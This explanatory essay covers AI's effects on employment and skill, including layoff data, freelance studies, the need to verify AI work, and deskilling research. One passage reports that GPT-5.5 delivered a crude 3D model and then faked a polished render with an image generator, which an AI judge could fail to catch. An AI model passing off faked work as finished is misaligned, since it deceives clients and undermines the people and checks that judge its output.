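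Companies are attributing more layoffs to AI. They attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to it in the first half of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, cited in Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. If that count is comparable to Goldman's, those six months account for about half of Goldman's total for three and a half years.

Layoff counts leave out jobs that companies decide not to fill, and those may matter more to young people. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then tracked employment in each age group.

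The first version of the study found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of software developers in that age group had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The economists suggested that AI can more easily supply the textbook knowledge a new graduate offers than the knowledge people gain on the job.

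The economists compared workers within the same firm so that they wouldn't mistake a company's overall shrinkage for an effect of AI. If a company cut all its young staff equally, those cuts didn't count. It contributed to the estimate only if young workers in exposed jobs, such as programming, fared worse than its young workers in jobs less exposed to AI.

The main objection is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same year that interest rates rose sharply and technology companies ended a hiring boom. The economists found the same pattern when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. But comparing workers within a firm can't rule out every other cause, because a company short of money might stop hiring junior analysts before receptionists, whatever AI can do.

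Other studies found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American workforce had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after computers or the internet arrived. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either measure through 2024.

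These results are compatible with the Stanford study. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose many jobs without changing the national average much. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, a 2025 study by the economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, also found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't. The adopting firms mainly hired fewer juniors rather than laying them off.

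All of these studies used data from 2025 or earlier, when the best agent could complete only one in 40 projects on the Remote Labor Index, so they are weak evidence about how the models of late 2026 will affect employment.

### Freelancers may feel it first

Clients can stop hiring freelancers without firing anyone, so an effect of AI might appear sooner in freelance work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than 2.2 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%.

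The study also found that in the exposed categories, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Clients shifted toward cheaper freelancers. AI may therefore make experience less valuable even for people who keep getting work.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, is more encouraging. It found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts. The study's findings don't contradict the less encouraging ones, because clients may be ordering fewer translations and more AI projects. A translator would gain from that change only by learning to do the new work.

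### Did AI really cause the layoff?

AI caused a layoff only if the company would have kept the worker without it. A company's announcement can't establish that, and companies have reasons to mention AI even when it had little to do with the decision. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it overhired during the pandemic or that its sales are weak.

Amazon's job cuts in October 2025 show how hard it is to tell whether AI is replacing workers. The company told employees it was eliminating about 14,000 corporate jobs and, in the same message, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Many people took AI to be the reason for the cuts. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy said they were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, but by the company's culture.

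Companies sometimes cut staff because of AI even though it has not taken over anyone's work. They may do it to help pay for data centers, or because they expect AI to do the work later. If that expectation is wrong, they may have to hire people again. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.

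Counts of announced layoffs can also be too low. A company that fears bad publicity may not mention AI, and one that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Challenger figure includes only companies that blamed AI in regulatory filings. Goldman's 208,000 is therefore best read as the number of layoffs that companies blamed on AI, not an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

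### Does someone have to check the work?

According to the summary of his Zurich talk in *Steve Wozniak*, Wozniak argued that AI won't replace human workers because they have to verify what it produces. He is right that AI's work needs checking, as its error rates show, but that does not mean workers will keep their jobs.

The best evidence for his premise comes from an attempt to replace human checkers. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. When they tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively.

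Such a judge can miss faked work, as one of GPT-5.5's projects shows. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model, then faked a good picture with an image generator. A person could discover this by opening the model in the right software, but the Center for AI Safety says AI judges struggle to operate such programs, just as AI workers do.

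But checking usually takes less time than doing the work. Suppose 100 translators each need ten hours to translate a long document, and checking an AI translation takes two. Each translator can now check five documents in the time it took to translate one. If customers order no more documents than before, 20 translators can check them all, and the other 80 lose their jobs even though a person has verified every page. All 100 keep their jobs only if customers order five times as many documents.

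That example assumes that every AI translation is good enough. Let c be the time needed to check a piece of work, as a share of the time needed to do it, and let s be the share of the AI's work that passes. If a person redoes everything that fails from scratch, the average time per piece is

c + (1 − s)

AI saves time only if s, the share of its work that passes the check, is greater than c, the time needed to check a piece as a fraction of the time needed to do it. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, more than a fifth of the AI's work has to pass. The table assumes that customers order the same amount of work as before and that the employer sends every piece to AI first.

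| Share of AI work that passes | Time per piece, compared with doing it by hand | Workers needed for the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 118% | 118 |
| 15.8% | 104% | 104 |
| 41.3% | 79% | 79 |
| 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 100% | 20% | 20 |

The first three rows use the best scores on the Remote Labor Index from October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026. Under these assumptions, an employer would have wasted time by using AI in October 2025 or July 2026 but saved about a fifth of the time in November. Wozniak's friend who programmed with Copilot was near the break-even point, since he found that fixing its work took about as much effort as doing the work himself. His experience was a reasonable argument against replacing workers at the time, but it stops being one once the tool improves.

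The fifth is only an illustration, because checking time varies widely with the work. Employers can also do better than the table suggests by giving AI only the projects it is good at, or by repairing its work instead of starting again. But checking could get harder as AI improves. Mollick writes that the remaining weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. A checker may need longer to find a poor judgment in a long report than to find a wrong date.

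Making work cheaper can increase demand for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models helped engineers move software to new systems in projects that would otherwise have been infeasible. No one lost a job to AI on those projects, because nobody would have done them without it. The economist James Bessen has described a similar effect in American banking. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines helped reduce the average number of tellers in a city branch from 20 to 13, but banks opened 43% more city branches because each one was cheaper to run. The total number of tellers in those branches therefore stayed at about 93% of its earlier level (13/20 × 1.43).

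The number of bank branches needed to grow by about half to make up for the change, and it grew by 43%, which was nearly enough. The translators would need their market to grow by 400%, to five times its size. Few people want five times as many legal contracts or tax returns just because they have become cheaper, though they might want five times as much software.

Checking can also be worse paid than the work it replaces. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) describes a Guardian report that listings for cleaning up AI output had risen by 87%. This supports Wozniak's claim that AI needs human help, although the increase could mean few jobs if there were few to begin with. Freelancers said that clients offered too little for the work. Clients may not see why repairing something that already looks finished should cost much.

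### Is AI like a calculator?

Wozniak, who compared AI to calculators, designed scientific calculators at Hewlett-Packard before Apple. He recalled in Zurich, without apparent regret, that engineers had only slide rules for scientific calculations until the calculator came along and "just took over the world".

When engineers gave up the slide rule, they lost a habit that caught mistakes. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so its user has to estimate whether the answer should be about 30 or about 300. A calculator supplies the decimal point, and someone who has pressed the wrong key may not notice that the answer is ten times too large.

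Research in schools suggests that calculators did limited damage. In 1986 the education researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculator use. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students often improved. The exception was fourth grade, where steady use seemed to hold children back. This may be because children of about nine are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them.

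Comparing AI to a calculator is reassuring only up to a point. A calculator almost never gets the sum wrong, so people can safely forget long division. It also does only one narrow step, and the user still has to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can choose the method, carry it out and explain the result, but it may get any of these wrong, and a person who has lost the skill can no longer tell.

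Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than personal computers did. Wozniak told Fox Business that personal computers had started this kind of dependence.

### What the deskilling studies found

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four clinics in Poland that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

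The researchers looked only at examinations the doctors did without AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

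Something other than lost skill could also explain the drop. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI, so the two groups may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 before. Even with AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived. If AI helped at all, something besides lost skill may have lowered the rate.

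A randomized trial avoids this problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, from January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need when checking it. The researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the result ran against its commercial interest. But they tested people immediately after a single short session, and the assistant was a chatbot, not an agent of the kind that now writes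 whole programs.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a later study from 2026 by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, reports randomized experiments with a much larger sample of 1,222 people. AI helped some of them with tasks such as math problems and reading comprehension. When they then had to work without it, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. About ten minutes of help was enough for this effect. Such a short experiment can't show that anyone permanently lost an ability, and some participants may just have been annoyed to lose the help.

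### Who will be able to check?

If AI did a job completely and reliably, people would have little need for the skill in that job, just as few drivers need to know how to harness a horse. But if Wozniak is right and employers keep people to verify AI's work, those people will still need the skill, and they will get less practice at it if they spend their days checking the work instead of doing it.

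Suppose AI makes a serious mistake in ten of every 100 documents, and a checker catches nine of them, so one gets through. In the Polish study, the doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the checker's rate fell as much, she would catch about seven mistakes and miss three. Customers would then receive about three times as many faulty documents, even though the AI was no worse than before.

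The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about factories and aircraft. She argued that when a machine does the routine work, the operator loses practice but still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the operator needs the most skill. Pilots practice emergencies in simulators for this reason, but most office workers have nothing similar.

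The people who check AI's work today mostly learned by doing that work themselves. If employers give AI the simple tasks that beginners used to practice on, and hire fewer beginners, fewer experienced people will be available to replace today's checkers when they retire. The Stanford study's finding that young workers lost ground while older ones did not is consistent with this, but it is too early to know whether a shortage will follow.

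### Using AI without losing the skill

How people use AI affects how much they learn. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had AI write or debug their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or who questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65% or more, about the same as those who had no AI. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. Some of these groups also had only two or three people.

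Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested the same idea with random assignment in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced math with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but when they later took an exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and students who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

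The hints prevented most of the harm but did not make the students better at math than the others. Still, the hints are closer to what Wozniak has long wanted from computers. He taught fifth graders for eight years, and in Zurich he recalled that members of his computer club in the 1970s were excited that a machine could tell students right away whether their answers were correct, without the wait until the next day's class.

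Schools can choose a chatbot that gives hints because their purpose is to teach. An employer usually wants the work done, and asking AI for a finished answer is often the quickest way to get it. Having employees do some of the work without AI would keep them in practice, but it takes time now, and another company may get the benefit if they leave.
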